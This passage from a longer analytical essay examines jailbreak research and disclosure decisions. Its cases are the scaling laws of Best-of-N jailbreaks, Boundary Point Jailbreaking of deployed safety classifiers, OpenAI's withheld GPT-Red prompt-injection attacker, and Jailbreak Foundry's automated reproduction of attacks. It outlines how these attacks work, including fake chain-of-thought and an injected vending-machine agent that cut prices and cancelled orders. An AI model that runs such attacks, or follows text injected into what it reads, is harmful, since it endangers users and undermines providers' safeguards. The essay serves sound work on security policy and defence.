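| Average of the four groups | 3% | 19% | 43% | 68% | 91% |

Each group goes from mostly safe to almost fully broken within about two columns, but the groups do so one after another, so the average climbs steadily across the table.

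With many requests instead of four groups, the result depends on how common the very hard ones are. Suppose the density of requests with success chance *p* is *C* *p*^(*b*−1) near zero, where *C* is a constant. For small *p*, (1 − *p*)^*N* is close to e^(−*Np*). The share of requests that survive *N* attempts is then roughly the integral of *C* *p*^(*b*−1) e^(−*Np*) over *p*, which equals *C* Γ(*b*) *N*^(−*b*), where Γ is the gamma function and Γ(*b*) is a constant. When few requests survive, −log(ASR) is almost equal to the surviving share, so it follows the power law that Hughes and colleagues found. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse, that under mild conditions a power law in the number of attempts can arise only from a distribution with this shape near zero.

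A *b* of 0.277 means that the density rises steeply towards zero, so many requests are very hard to break on a model like Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a few are easy. Hughes and colleagues also found that the order of difficulty was similar across most models, with rank correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8, which supports the idea that requests differ in this way. The explanation also covers the main exception to the power law, Llama 3 8B. Every request succeeded against that model within the allowed attempts, so there were no extremely hard requests to slow the average down, and its curve rose faster than any power law.

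If a developer made every attempt ten times less likely to succeed, on every request, an attacker would need about ten times as many attempts for the same result. The curve would shift but keep its slope. On the fitted curve for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the share of requests on which 10,000 attempts succeed would fall only from 78% to 62%. To stop the success rate from rising with more attempts, the developer would have to reduce the chance of success to zero for some requests or limit how many attempts one person can make.

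### The dispute over the power law

Researchers agree that success rises with the number of attempts, but in 2026 they disagreed about what happens beyond the measured range. This matters to a developer who can run only a hundred attempts per request and wants to know what a better-funded attacker could do.

*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) had already criticised the usual practice of fitting a straight line to the logarithms. The points on the curve all come from the same attempts, so they aren't independent, and some are much noisier than others. A power law usually holds only for large *N*, so a line fitted to a small number of attempts can have the wrong slope. Kazdan and colleagues add that some sets of requests may not follow a power law at all.

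They proposed estimating how difficulty varies between requests and calculating the curve from that. Feng and colleagues applied this approach to Best-of-N jailbreaks. They assume that the success chances follow a Beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and has two parameters, α and β. The share of surviving requests is then approximately Γ(α+β)/Γ(β) × *N*^(−α), so α has the role of *b*. Using 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 points. A simpler method, which treats each request's observed success rate as its true chance, was off by 12.04 points. It fails because it assigns zero chance of success to any request that survives 100 attempts, no matter how many more are made.

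Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) report in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* that growth in the success rate can switch from a power law to a much faster form. In their formula, the share of requests that survive all *N* attempts is proportional to *N*^(−*ν*) e^(−*μN*). The constant *μ* is positive if even the safest request has some minimum chance of a harmful response, and the exponential term then dominates once *N* is large enough. If some requests are arbitrarily close to perfectly safe, *μ* is zero and only the power law remains. They saw the slower growth when they sampled responses to ordinary requests, and the faster growth when the prompts to a weak model contained text optimised to jailbreak it. A stronger OpenAI model still followed the power law when its prompts contained such text.

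Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, rejects the fixed power law and offers a different explanation for the exponential phase. In his model, which draws on the physics of glass, each request has a barrier that an attempt must cross, and the barrier heights roughly follow a bell curve. Extremely hard requests are then rarer than a power law requires, so the exponent keeps rising as the easier requests are jailbroken. In his data, the exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at a few hundred, without levelling off.

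Biroli attributes the exponential phase to the limited size of the test set, and the invented example above is limited in the same way. Between 10,000 and 100,000 attempts, its surviving share would drop from 9% to about 0.001%, but only because no request in it has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding per attempt. Adding harder requests would postpone the drop. Biroli tested his explanation by drawing random subsets from 400 requests, and found that the exponential phase began later in larger subsets. This is good evidence that the size of the test set caused the switch in his own experiments. It doesn't directly refute Halder and colleagues, who found the switch mainly under a stronger kind of attack.

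His forecasts were also better. When he predicted the surviving share at up to 10,000 attempts from the first 100, he was typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 on one model and 1.9 on the other for the Beta method. But he tested only open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and most of his experiments added noise to the model's internal representation of the text instead of changing its letters. His main judge was also poor. When people checked a sample of the responses it had flagged from one model, only 14% were harmful. The advantage remained when he used stricter labels.

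*Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* proposes another curve, a saturating exponential, which rises quickly and then levels off as the attacker uses more computing power.

Biroli's account fits the original results in that Hughes and colleagues' forecasts were too low for the models that proved easiest to break, as forecasts from a fixed power law would be if the exponent rises with *N*. The fixed law still summarizes the published curves well up to 10,000 attempts, but a developer who uses it to argue that a model would withstand far more attempts than anyone has tried may be too optimistic.

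### When the description is nearly the program

The team took more care over disclosure than the PAIR paper describes. Anthropic, whose Claude models were among the targets, was involved from the start because several of the researchers worked there. In the announcement of *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, the team say they first told other leading AI companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. They then released the code so that others could measure the risk of misuse and design defences. They don't say how much notice the companies had, and the companies had no single flaw to fix in the meantime.

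Withholding the code would have achieved very little. The abstract describes the whole method in one sentence, which a programmer could turn into a working program in perhaps an hour. The programmer would still have to decide how much to change the text, but Hughes and colleagues say they put minimal effort into optimising their changes, so choosing their settings probably took little expertise. The judge was an existing model with a published grading prompt, and an attacker who wants the answer to one question can read the responses instead of using a judge.

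Even someone who read only the headline of 404 Media's news story and the line below it would have understood most of the attack. The irregular capitalization in the headline, *APpaREnTLy THiS iS hoW yoU JaIlBreAk AI*, is one kind of change the program makes to prompts, and the line below explains that the algorithm keeps altering prompts until one works.

The repository's recordings of people reading the harmful requests aloud are the only part that a one-sentence description of the method couldn't replace. They save researchers money and make speech experiments comparable, but they are of little use to attackers, who can read the requests aloud themselves.

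The code did help people who can run a program but can't write a short one. Most of the method's success comes from trying hundreds of variations, which is hard to do by hand. This group must have been small even in 2024, because running the program also requires installing the software and setting up paid access to a model.

Publishing the successful prompts would have mattered even less. When Hughes and colleagues sent them again, the prompts produced a harmful response only about 20% of the time, averaged over text, images and speech. The average for text alone was about 30%, ranging from 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *The Great Pretender* (2026) separates attacks that succeed at least once in several attempts from attacks that succeed every time. A prompt with a 20% chance of success works at least once in three tries about half of the time, but works all three times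 less than 1% of the time.

A saved prompt with a 20% chance of success is still much better than a new random attempt on a hard request, so it would help somebody who wanted the answer to the same question. But it doesn't help with any other question, and the person who found it already has the answer. The successful prompts also share no pattern that a reader could copy. The useful part is the search, which anyone can repeat, and a large archive of prompts like JailbreakBench's would add little to it.

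So the main decision was whether to describe the method at all. The paper's most useful information for an attacker may have been its result: crude, repeated attempts work on leading models, cost a few dollars and are more likely to succeed the longer they continue. An attacker who knew only that a single harmful request almost always fails might have given up after ten tries. None of this was entirely new, since researchers had already used repeated sampling and automatic mutation of prompts to get past refusals. Somebody would probably have published a similar method before long.

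Developers needed the same result, and no one could share it with the whole field without also giving it to attackers. A test with one attempt per request would have made Claude 3.5 Sonnet look almost perfectly safe. Ranking attacks by their single-attempt success can also lead developers to work on the wrong one. Feng and colleagues found that a specially trained attacker model beat Best-of-N on GPT-4.1-mini when each had one attempt, but Best-of-N was ahead when each had 15 and led by about 17 points at 1,000.

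The number of attempts is also what a provider can control most. Best-of-N has to send garbled versions of the same harmful request hundreds or thousands of times, which gives the provider many chances to notice and ban the account. This protection works equally well whether the attacker downloaded the program or wrote it. Open models lack it because an attacker can run them privately for as long as they can pay for the computing.

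## Boundary Point Jailbreaking: an algorithm published without its code

In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported that an automated attack called Boundary Point Jailbreaking had defeated safety classifiers that Anthropic and OpenAI use on their deployed models. The institute published the main idea but not the code. The code probably matters a great deal for this attack, whereas withholding the code for Best-of-N sampling would have protected almost nothing.

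### What the institute released and what it kept

Davies and colleagues (2026) set out the decision in the impact statement of *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*. They told both companies about the attack at least six weeks before publication. Both companies replicated it with the institute and were working on defences by the time the paper came out. Davies and colleagues published the core algorithm but withheld the code, the attack strings and what they call "significant algorithmic details". The paper therefore gives more than a general description, but less than the complete method in the PAIR paper.

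Six weeks' notice may have been short. According to *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, UK AISI's blog post about the paper, a researcher at a leading company took several weeks to reproduce the attack, even with the institute's help. If that work fell within the notice period, it left little time to build and test a defence. Both companies had specific countermeasures by publication, though the institute doesn't say how well these worked. Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 risk report that privately found jailbreaks had taken longer to fix than it had hoped, and that it was still fixing the most recent one. It isn't clear whether the institute's attack was among them.

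As far as the impact statement shows, the notice also went only to the companies whose systems the institute had tested. Anyone else who relied on similar classifiers presumably learned of the attack at the same time as attackers. The Best-of-N team, by contrast, used an industry body to warn other leading developers.

Few researchers could copy even this arrangement, because the institute already had a working relationship with both companies. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (September 2025) describes an agreement under which the institute tested several versions of the company's classifiers before release. Most people who find a jailbreak have no such relationship, and AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* argued in August 2026 that researchers lack any safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks.

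Outsiders can't rerun the experiments without the code, but confirmation from two companies partly makes up for that. UK AISI reports that Anthropic confirmed it knew of no earlier fully automated black-box attack that had succeeded against its classifiers, and that OpenAI confirmed a similar but narrower claim. Neither company had an obvious reason to exaggerate a weakness in its own product. ICML 2026, a major machine learning conference, accepted the paper without public code, so withholding the code didn't keep the paper from an academic audience.

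Maple and colleagues later recommended that independent reviewers check results whose prompts and code stay private. The institute disclosed more about its algorithm than Maple and colleagues did about their attacks, but it checked its results less thoroughly, since the replications it reports came from the affected companies.

### The reasons for publishing

Davies and colleagues give three reasons why they think publication does more good than harm. First, they trace the weakness to basic properties of classifier-based defences rather than to a single bug that a developer can patch, and they think people who use such defences for other purposes should also know about it.

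As with TAP, there was no fix to wait for at the time. But a weakness that nobody can patch stays useful to attackers for longer, so the lack of a fix favours publication only if defenders can respond in some other way. The authors think they can, because the attack needs a very large number of queries and the classifier flags many of them, so a provider that looks at many queries together may notice it.

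Another of their reasons is that defenders need to know that checking one exchange at a time is not enough. This is a strong reason to announce the result but a weaker reason to publish the algorithm, because the advice to look for suspicious patterns across many queries makes sense without it. A company that wanted to run the attack against its own classifiers would also need more than the paper contains.

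Without the published algorithm, outside experts would have had to trust that the weakness was general and not specific to two products, and developers could have ignored the warning more easily.

*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on preventing rivals from copying a model through its answers, cites the attack in arguing for defences that examine related queries together. The paper also explains why this is hard to do. Attackers reportedly spread their queries over several accounts in different places, and existing defences of this kind probably detect attacks only in hindsight.

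The remaining reason is that the core idea is natural enough for sophisticated attackers to be exploring it already. The impact statement contains no direct evidence for this, which would be hard to get because such attackers have good reason to keep quiet. Some facts count against it. UK AISI says that human testers had spent more than 3,700 hours attacking Anthropic's classifiers, with one fully successful attack. Anthropic was also paying outsiders to report jailbreaks through a bug bounty, so a skilled person with the same idea could have earned money from it.

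Publishing the algorithm without its code makes most sense if the idea is easy and the engineering is hard, which may be the case. The most capable groups gain little from an idea they already have or soon would have, and the least capable can't use it without the missing parts. Those in between gain most, because they wouldn't have thought of the approach but could finish the work after reading about it. The risk of publishing therefore depends largely on how many of them there are, which depends on how much work the paper leaves undone.

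### What the code would have saved

The attack took months to develop but was cheap to run. UK AISI estimates that finding one jailbreak takes about 660,000 queries and $330 for Anthropic's classifiers, and about 800,000 queries and $210 for OpenAI's.

Four weeks of work by a researcher who earns $200,000 a year costs about $15,000, more than 45 times the $330. Four weeks is a guess at "several weeks", and the researcher who needed that long had help. Somebody who received working code would avoid nearly all of this expense. By comparison, PAIR's code saved a competent programmer perhaps a few days, and the code for Best-of-N about an hour.

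Publishing the attack strings would also have saved attackers the $330. Unlike successful Best-of-N prompts, the institute's jailbreaks worked on harmful questions that it hadn't used to find them, so anyone with such a string could have reused it until the company blocked it.

In its risk report, Anthropic judges that someone seeking lasting help with a chemical or biological weapon would most likely get it from a highly effective universal jailbreak that is easy to find with an internet search. Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak that had become public since it introduced its upgraded classifiers in May 2025. The institute could have made one public by printing its strings.

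The case for withholding the code is similar. UK AISI notes that Anthropic designed its classifiers to resist less skilled people, who may have smaller query budgets and less time to develop an attack. An attack that takes experts months to develop is mostly beyond those people, but a downloadable program could have made it much easier for them to get past the classifiers.

Still, the code wouldn't have let a stranger run the attack on Anthropic for $330. The institute used accounts that were exempt from bans, and it expects an ordinary account to lose access after repeated flags. The code would have been more dangerous to a provider that used classifiers but didn't follow up on the flags.

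Attackers may also have had easier targets. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost of getting reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks at under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two models that did badly in the search for universal jailbreaks. Anyone who could get good enough help from a less protected model had little need to spend months on a better protected one. This reduces the added risk from the institute's paper, though it would matter less if other developers caught up or if the best-protected models were also much more capable.

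### The test with engineers

The authors checked their own impression of how hard the missing work was by watching experienced research engineers try to implement the algorithm from the public paper. They concluded that implementing it would take substantial further research and development. The PAIR, TAP and Best-of-N teams don't seem to have tried anything similar. Such a test is a good idea because it comes close to measuring what a reader can do with the text alone.

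Davies and colleagues give the test only one sentence in the impact statement. The table lists it beside the attempt by the researcher at a leading company, the only other one for which the institute gives some detail.

| | Engineers whom the authors watched | Researcher at a leading company |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | Not given | One |
| Material | The public paper | Not given |
| Help from the institute | None mentioned | Yes |
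| Time | Not given | Several weeks |
| Outcome | Much more work needed | Reproduced the attack |
| Use of coding agents | Not given | Not given |

If none of the engineers succeeded, the strength of that evidence would depend on how many had tried. With three engineers, the result would still be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with up to 63% of similar engineers being able to do it. With ten, the limit falls to 26%, and with thirty, to about 10%. Even 10% isn't very reassuring if hundreds of capable people might try, because one of them could post a working program for everyone else.

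The time limit matters just as much, because a failure after a month of full-time work would be far stronger evidence than a failure after an afternoon. The impact statement also doesn't specify whether the engineers were trying to defeat a deployed classifier or a simpler practice target, whether they worked at the institute, or what would have counted as success.

The failure to mention coding agents is probably the omission that has aged worst. By 2026 an attacker could have had one do much of the programming, and software can already rebuild attacks from papers that disclose more detail. The test overstated the difficulty even at the time if the engineers worked without such tools, and if they did use them, the result still applies only to the tools of early 2026.

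A later result from Anthropic suggests that this kind of work is speeding up quickly. In an October 2026 update to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company compared its automated system for attacking safeguards with the best entries in its bug bounties, using eight questions and three generations of its biological weapons classifiers. The system did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks to months. Anthropic hasn't released the system, and a company attacking its own product has advantages that outsiders lack. But the need for several weeks of expert labour is a weaker barrier when machines can do more of that labour.

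The company researcher's case is better evidence than the engineers', because it has at least a rough time and a clear outcome. If the institute shared the withheld details and the work still took weeks, the details were only part of the obstacle, and working code would have removed most of the rest. If the institute gave only general advice, the details may have been the main obstacle. Either way, an equally skilled outsider with only the paper would probably have needed longer.

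So the paper's conclusion is believable. In early 2026, a competent programmer could not have rebuilt the attack from the paper in a few days. The evidence doesn't show how long that would remain true, or how much the missing details would hinder a team with money and patience. Needing several weeks of a specialist's time will stop most hobbyists, but it is a small expense for a government.

### Whether anyone else has rebuilt it

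Ten months after publication, nobody outside the institute and the companies seems to have reported reproducing the attack against a deployed safety classifier. Zhu, Wang and colleagues ran it successfully against Anthropic's classifiers in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), but they work at Anthropic. Davies and colleagues also thank a Zihan Wang for replicating the original work.

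*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Mila, McGill University and Microsoft, is the nearest outside case. It used a simplified procedure, also called Boundary Point Jailbreaking, to test how models respond in African languages. The procedure targeted the models' own refusals, not deployed classifiers, so the study doesn't reproduce the institute's result.

The absence of public copies is only weak evidence that withholding the code worked. A criminal or an intelligence service that rebuilt the attack would have no reason to announce it, and a small public repository is easy to miss. Independent researchers would also have to send hundreds of thousands of queries from accounts that the provider could ban, an obstacle even if they had the institute's code. Withholding and account bans have both been in place since the paper came out, so the lack of copies doesn't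 show how much each contributed.

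## GPT-Red: a trained attacker that OpenAI did not release

In July 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-Red, a language model it had trained to attack other models and would not release. A skilled team with enough time could rebuild the program that the UK AI Security Institute had withheld, but OpenAI withheld model weights, which outsiders could replace only by training their own model. GPT-Red's training used about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest runs of post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant.

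### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

GPT-Red specialises in prompt injection, which differs from jailbreaking in who attacks whom. In a jailbreak, the user wants something that the model should refuse. In a prompt injection, an outsider usually hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page, an email or a file, and the model follows them instead of the user's. The user is then the victim. For example, an AI agent might send their private files to a stranger. The paper *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) calls this indirect injection. In direct injection, somebody types instructions into the chat to override the instructions of the company running the product.

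Jailbreaks and injections also have different goals. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues point out in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that jailbreaks aim at seriously unsafe output, while an injection can aim at anything the user didn't want, even a reply in the wrong language. Training a model to refuse harmful requests therefore does little against injection, because an action such as sending an email is harmful only if the user didn't ask for it. But it is often easier to judge whether an injection succeeded. A simple program can check whether a model revealed a secret number, which avoids many of the judge errors that distort jailbreak results.

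OpenAI also trained GPT-Red to produce jailbreaks, but less than it trained it to produce prompt injections. Its main results are about injection, so they are weak evidence of how well it could get a model to explain how to make a weapon.

### How the training works

OpenAI started from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and used self-play, in which an attacker and a group of defender models train against each other. In each round, GPT-Red receives a goal, such as making a defender leak simulated private data, and one place it may write, such as a single search result. It can test drafts on the defender before submitting one. It earns a reward if the attack achieves the goal within the rules, and the defender earns a reward for resisting the attack and finishing its original task. Training updates the attacker and the defenders, so each side faces stronger opponents over time.

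Wallace and colleagues describe GPT-Red's training as the largest documented safety training run. OpenAI was already using a smaller-scale relative of the model by December 2025, when *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* described using reinforcement learning to automate attacks on its browser agent. According to the GPT-Red paper, precursors of the model have supplied attacks for training OpenAI's products since GPT-5.2.

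### Results against people and other models

The best-known result comes from a rerun of a public contest in late 2025, in which people wrote indirect injections for a fixed set of scenarios. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red succeeded on 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human testers. The target was GPT-5.1, an older model that had not trained on attacks from a strong automated attacker. GPT-Red had not trained on the contest's scenarios.

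The comparison probably overstates what the special training achieved. GPT-Red could test its attacks on the target before submitting them, which helps any attacker. Ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it couldn't test its attacks, and much better when it could. Wallace and colleagues say the result compares average success rates. If so, the 13% may be the success rate of a typical human attack, and the share of scenarios that at least one person solved could be higher. They add that GPT-Red isn't better than people in every respect, since people may think of new kinds of attack that it misses.

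A smaller experiment better isolates the effect of the training. GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 used the same tools to try to steal data from a coding agent in ten scenarios, with three runs each. They made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red solved harder ones. Ten scenarios are too few to estimate the difference precisely.

GPT-Red also successfully attacked a system in real use, an AI agent from Andon Labs that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 to sell at that price, and cancel another customer's order.

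OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. One type, called fake chain-of-thought, disguises planted text as the target's own reasoning. It worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, one version of the new model. Results on GPT-5.6 vary widely with the test. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models*, GPT-Red's strongest attacks succeeded over 90% of the time on an older GPT-5 model.

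| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Human attacks saved from the 2025 contest | 0% |
| GPT-Red's direct injections (Sol version) | 0.05% |
| New attacks by GPT-Red on the contest's scenarios | under 4% |
| Fake chain-of-thought (Sol version) | under 10% |
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks | under 23% |
| Attacks, data sets and types of task that OpenAI left out of training | 11% to under 50%, depending on the test |

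The 0.05% is the share of individual attempts that worked. If every attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker with 1,000 attempts would succeed about 39% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because the successes may be concentrated in a few weak spots. The 0.05% also comes from testing GPT-5.6 against the attacker whose attacks it trained on, which is an easier test than an unfamiliar attacker. The last row of the table is a better guide to unfamiliar attacks, which still succeeded fairly often.

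### Attackers trained outside OpenAI

Academic researchers have trained attackers with far fewer resources than OpenAI. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to find prompts that produce a given behaviour. They reported a 100% success rate on a subset of AdvBench, but this is weak evidence of how the method would perform against well-defended models. The research lab Transluce continued this line of work in September 2025 with investigator agents that it trained by reinforcement learning to jailbreak leading models.

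The closest academic counterpart to GPT-Red appeared two months after it. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter open model to write indirect prompt injections. They tested it on AgentDyn, a benchmark with 560 injection cases in which an agent does shopping, programming and everyday tasks. Within ten attempts per case, the model succeeded in 93.8% of cases against GPT-5.6 Luna and 45.0% against GPT-5.6 Terra. Two earlier methods that also use reinforcement learning scored 0% against both.

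Yin and colleagues trained the attacker on the programming cases and included them in the test, which raised the overall figures somewhat. On the shopping cases, which were new to the attacker, the success rate for Terra was 31.7%. A single attempt succeeded 18.3% of the time across all cases.

OpenAI's 0.05% figure is for direct injections on the Sol version of GPT-5.6, while Yin and colleagues used indirect injections on Luna and Terra, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other. The results from Yin and colleagues show that at least two versions of GPT-5.6 remained vulnerable to a small attacker that OpenAI hadn't trained.

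Yin and colleagues released their code, but their abstract doesn't mention releasing the trained weights. Someone with only the code has to repeat the training, which means renting processors and paying for many queries to commercial models. That is a real obstacle for a casual user but not for a company or a well-funded criminal group.

### What a trained attacker's weights contain

PAIR's ability to find jailbreaks lies mostly in its instructions, while a trained attacker's ability lies in billions of model weights. Its developers can describe the training and publish examples of its attacks, but they can't put the ability itself into writing. Describing the attacker is therefore more different from releasing it than in any of the earlier cases. A paper gives readers the idea, but they would still have to pay for a training run unless the weights were released too.

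GPT-Red's weights contain more than a collection of attacks, because the attacker learned to look for the particular weaknesses of each target. Wallace and colleagues took attacks that an early version had found on one of nine defenders and tried them on the other eight, where the attacks often lost their effect.

Yin and colleagues' experiments also suggest that a trained attacker can stay useful after the models it trained on are replaced. The version trained against Terra succeeded in 47.3% of cases against GPT-6 Luna and 35.5% against Muse Spark 1.2, though it had trained against neither. Further training against Muse Spark 1.2 raised the rate on that model to 82.3%. Anyone who downloads an attacker's weights could likewise train it further against a new model.

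### The case for keeping GPT-Red in-house

OpenAI says it keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it deploys so that malicious actors can't get the abilities it trained into GPT-Red. The company can still use the attacks to make its products more robust. The main attraction of in-house use is that the developer gets most of the defensive benefit without giving anyone else the attacker.

The argument is stronger here than for Best-of-N, which is easy to rebuild. Chris Choquette-Choo, one of the paper's lead authors, said in remarks reported by The Next Web that training such an attacker from the idea alone would not be trivial. Yin and colleagues' result weakens this somewhat, although nobody has compared their attacker with GPT-Red on the same test. They also developed their attacker from their own earlier work, so it probably made little difference to them that OpenAI published the idea.

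OpenAI would have had reason to keep the weights private even if they were harmless. GPT-Red is a modified GPT-5.5, and releasing it would have given competitors one of the company's most valuable products. So the decision doesn't show how dangerous OpenAI thinks the model is.

The company did publish a paper explaining the self-play method, the limits on what the attacker may change, the types of practice task and the results. Yin and colleagues note that details of the training recipe are missing. The paper also prints a number of complete attacks that worked on older models but not on GPT-5.6, along with the responses of both. These examples carry little risk for GPT-5.6, but Wallace and colleagues say that the fake chain-of-thought style works reliably on a wide range of models, which may include other developers' products. In its announcement, OpenAI says that it disclosed the vending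 machine's flaws but doesn't mention warning other developers about this type of attack. The Best-of-N team did warn other developers before publishing. Another research group found the fake chain-of-thought style independently, so keeping it secret might not have worked for long.

### The case against

Outsiders can't check most of OpenAI's claims about GPT-Red. Nobody else can rerun the contest with it, or find out how much of the 84% came from the training rather than from practising on the target. Outsiders can still test the finished products with their own attacks, as Yin and colleagues did. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* discusses another example, the AI Security Leaderboard run by the research organisation FAR.AI. Such tests are much better at revealing that a model is weak than at confirming that it is strong, because a better attacker might have succeeded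 where theirs failed.

Other developers can't use GPT-Red to test or train their own models either. This is a substantial loss, because those models haven't been trained against its attacks and are probably more vulnerable to them than GPT-5.6 is. For the same reason, they would be the easiest targets if OpenAI released the weights, and their users would be the most exposed.

OpenAI could avoid some of this conflict by running GPT-Red as a restricted service. OpenAI could use it to attack a developer's model on request and return the results, or let a body like the UK AI Security Institute run the tests. OpenAI would keep the weights, but it would have to verify that customers controlled the systems they wanted to test, and the successful attacks could still leak. Competitors might also be reluctant to show OpenAI their weaknesses. These problems seem manageable for a small group of vetted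 users, and the service would also let outsiders check the published results.

Another concern is that the capacity to build strong automated attackers is concentrating in a few large companies. OpenAI expects each more robust model to help train a stronger attacker, which then helps make the next model more robust. If this works, a company with strong models and plenty of computing power will keep improving its defences, while smaller developers have to rely on older public tools such as TAP. Anthropic also has an unreleased system for attacking its own safeguards. Public research like that of Yin and colleagues is one of the few ways for other developers to keep up.

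In-house use doesn't remove the hazard completely, because someone could steal the weights. The OECD's AI-generated entry *OpenAI Develops Powerful Offensive AI 'GPT-Red' for Security Testing* lists the model as a potential hazard for a similar reason, but notes that no harm had occurred. Theft would be worse than an ordinary leak of jailbreak prompts, and other developers might not know to prepare for it.

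## Jailbreak Foundry: software that turns attack papers into working code

Rebuilding GPT-Red from its paper would require paying for a training run. Most published attacks need no training, so a programmer can turn the paper into a working program by writing code alone. A competent programmer might need an hour for Best-of-N sampling and a few days for PAIR, but those are guesses. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how long AI agents take. Its system reads a paper about a jailbreak method and writes a program that carries it out, taking 28.2 minutes per attack on average. The programs succeeded about as often as the papers had reported.

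The team, from the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Tsinghua University and the University of Melbourne, posted the paper in February 2026 and presented it in July as a talk in the ICML session *Oral 3F AI Safety & Jailbreaks*. They built the system because model safety tests go out of date. Engineers have to add each new attack to a testing framework by hand, often weeks or months after it is published.

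### How the system works

Three AI agents divide the work. A planner reads the paper, including its appendices, and writes a detailed specification. A coder turns the specification into a program and checks that it runs. An auditor compares the program with the specification line by line and lists what is missing or wrong. The coder and auditor repeat this until the auditor finds no faults or they reach a fixed limit. If the attack's inventors have published their own code, the agents consult it to resolve anything the paper leaves unclear.

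Fang and colleagues then test the program under the original paper's conditions, with the same target model and, where possible, the same judge. If the success rate is more than 10 percentage points below the published one, another agent makes one attempt to find and fix the cause.

The agents build on a shared library of about 2,000 lines that does what every attack needs, such as sending messages to models and recording the results. On average, it supplies 82.5% of the code behind an attack. The rest can be very short, as with DeepInception, an attack whose core is 18 lines long. The 28.2 minutes therefore cover only the part specific to each attack, and exclude both the general work people had already done and the full test of the finished program.

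The median run took 25 minutes, the range was 3 to 96 minutes, and 82% finished within an hour. In a sample of 12 attacks, the agents processed 3.9 million tokens (pieces of text) per attack. Most of this was repeated text, for which providers charge much less, so the bill was probably about $10 or less per attack. Fang and colleagues didn't time human programmers on the same papers, so nobody knows how much faster the agents were. The usual delay of weeks or months is presumably mostly time spent waiting for an engineer to start.

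### How close the copies came

The test covered 30 attacks from 26 papers. The agents had official code for 22 of the attacks and built the other eight from the papers' text alone. On average, the copies' success rates were 0.26 percentage points above the published ones.

That average overstates how closely the copies matched their papers, because results that were too high cancel out results that were too low. One copy's success rate was 20 points above the published rate and another's was 16 points below, yet those two errors average +2. The mean absolute difference, which ignores the direction of each error, was 5.7 points. Eighteen of the 30 copies came within 5 points of the published rate, and six were off by more than 10. The PAIR copy succeeded on 64% of requests against GPT-4, compared with 62% in the original paper. The TAP copy succeeded on 86% against GPT-4o, compared with 94%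 in the original.

Giving weak reproductions a second attempt also raised the average. Only attacks that fell short of their published rates could get one, and six did. Their first scores were 16.2 points too low on average. If those six had not improved, the overall mean would have been between 1 and 2 points below the published rates.

Some of the individual errors must be due to chance. Many of the rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests tests with 50 requests. If an attack's true success rate is 80%, two runs of the same program on separate sets of 50 requests would differ by about 6 points on average. Repeating the same requests would reduce this difference, but a typical gap of 5.7 points still isn't much evidence of a faulty copy. The gaps of 16 points or more are harder to explain by chance.

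A matching success rate isn't strong evidence of a faithful copy either. When Nguyen and colleagues scored PAIR's responses from Llama 2 with three judges, they got success rates of 88%, 60% and 8%. A copy with a defect could therefore match the published figure because its judge was more lenient. Fang and colleagues recognised the problem and compared four of their programs with the official code by hand. They found small differences in settings and some unused extra code, but no change to how the attacks worked. They did not check the eight programs built from text this way.

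An attacker needs a program that works, even if it isn't a faithful copy of the one in the paper. The copy that scored 20 points higher than its paper reported would therefore be more useful to an attacker than a faithful one.

### Text alone compared with text and code

The eight attacks that the agents built from text had an average success rate of 85.6%, compared with a published average of 90.0%. The weakest copy succeeded on 75% of requests. The 22 copies built with official code averaged about 2 points above the published rates, but these are different attacks, so the gap between the groups may have little to do with the code. For three of the eight attacks built from text, people had judged the original responses, while Fang and colleagues used GPT-4o, which could have raised or lowered the measured rates.

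Fang and colleagues made a better comparison by using the same five attacks with and without the official code. Their results are the most direct evidence so far on what official code adds to a paper. The text-only rates below are calculated from the other figures they report.

| Attack | Lines of attack-specific code | Published rate | Copy from text alone | Copy from text and code | Gain from code |
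|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EquaCode | 118 | 87% | 91% | 96% | 5 points |
| ABJ | 501 | 82% | 82% | 87% | 5 points |
| SATA-ELP | 665 | 48% | 54% | 64% | 10 points |
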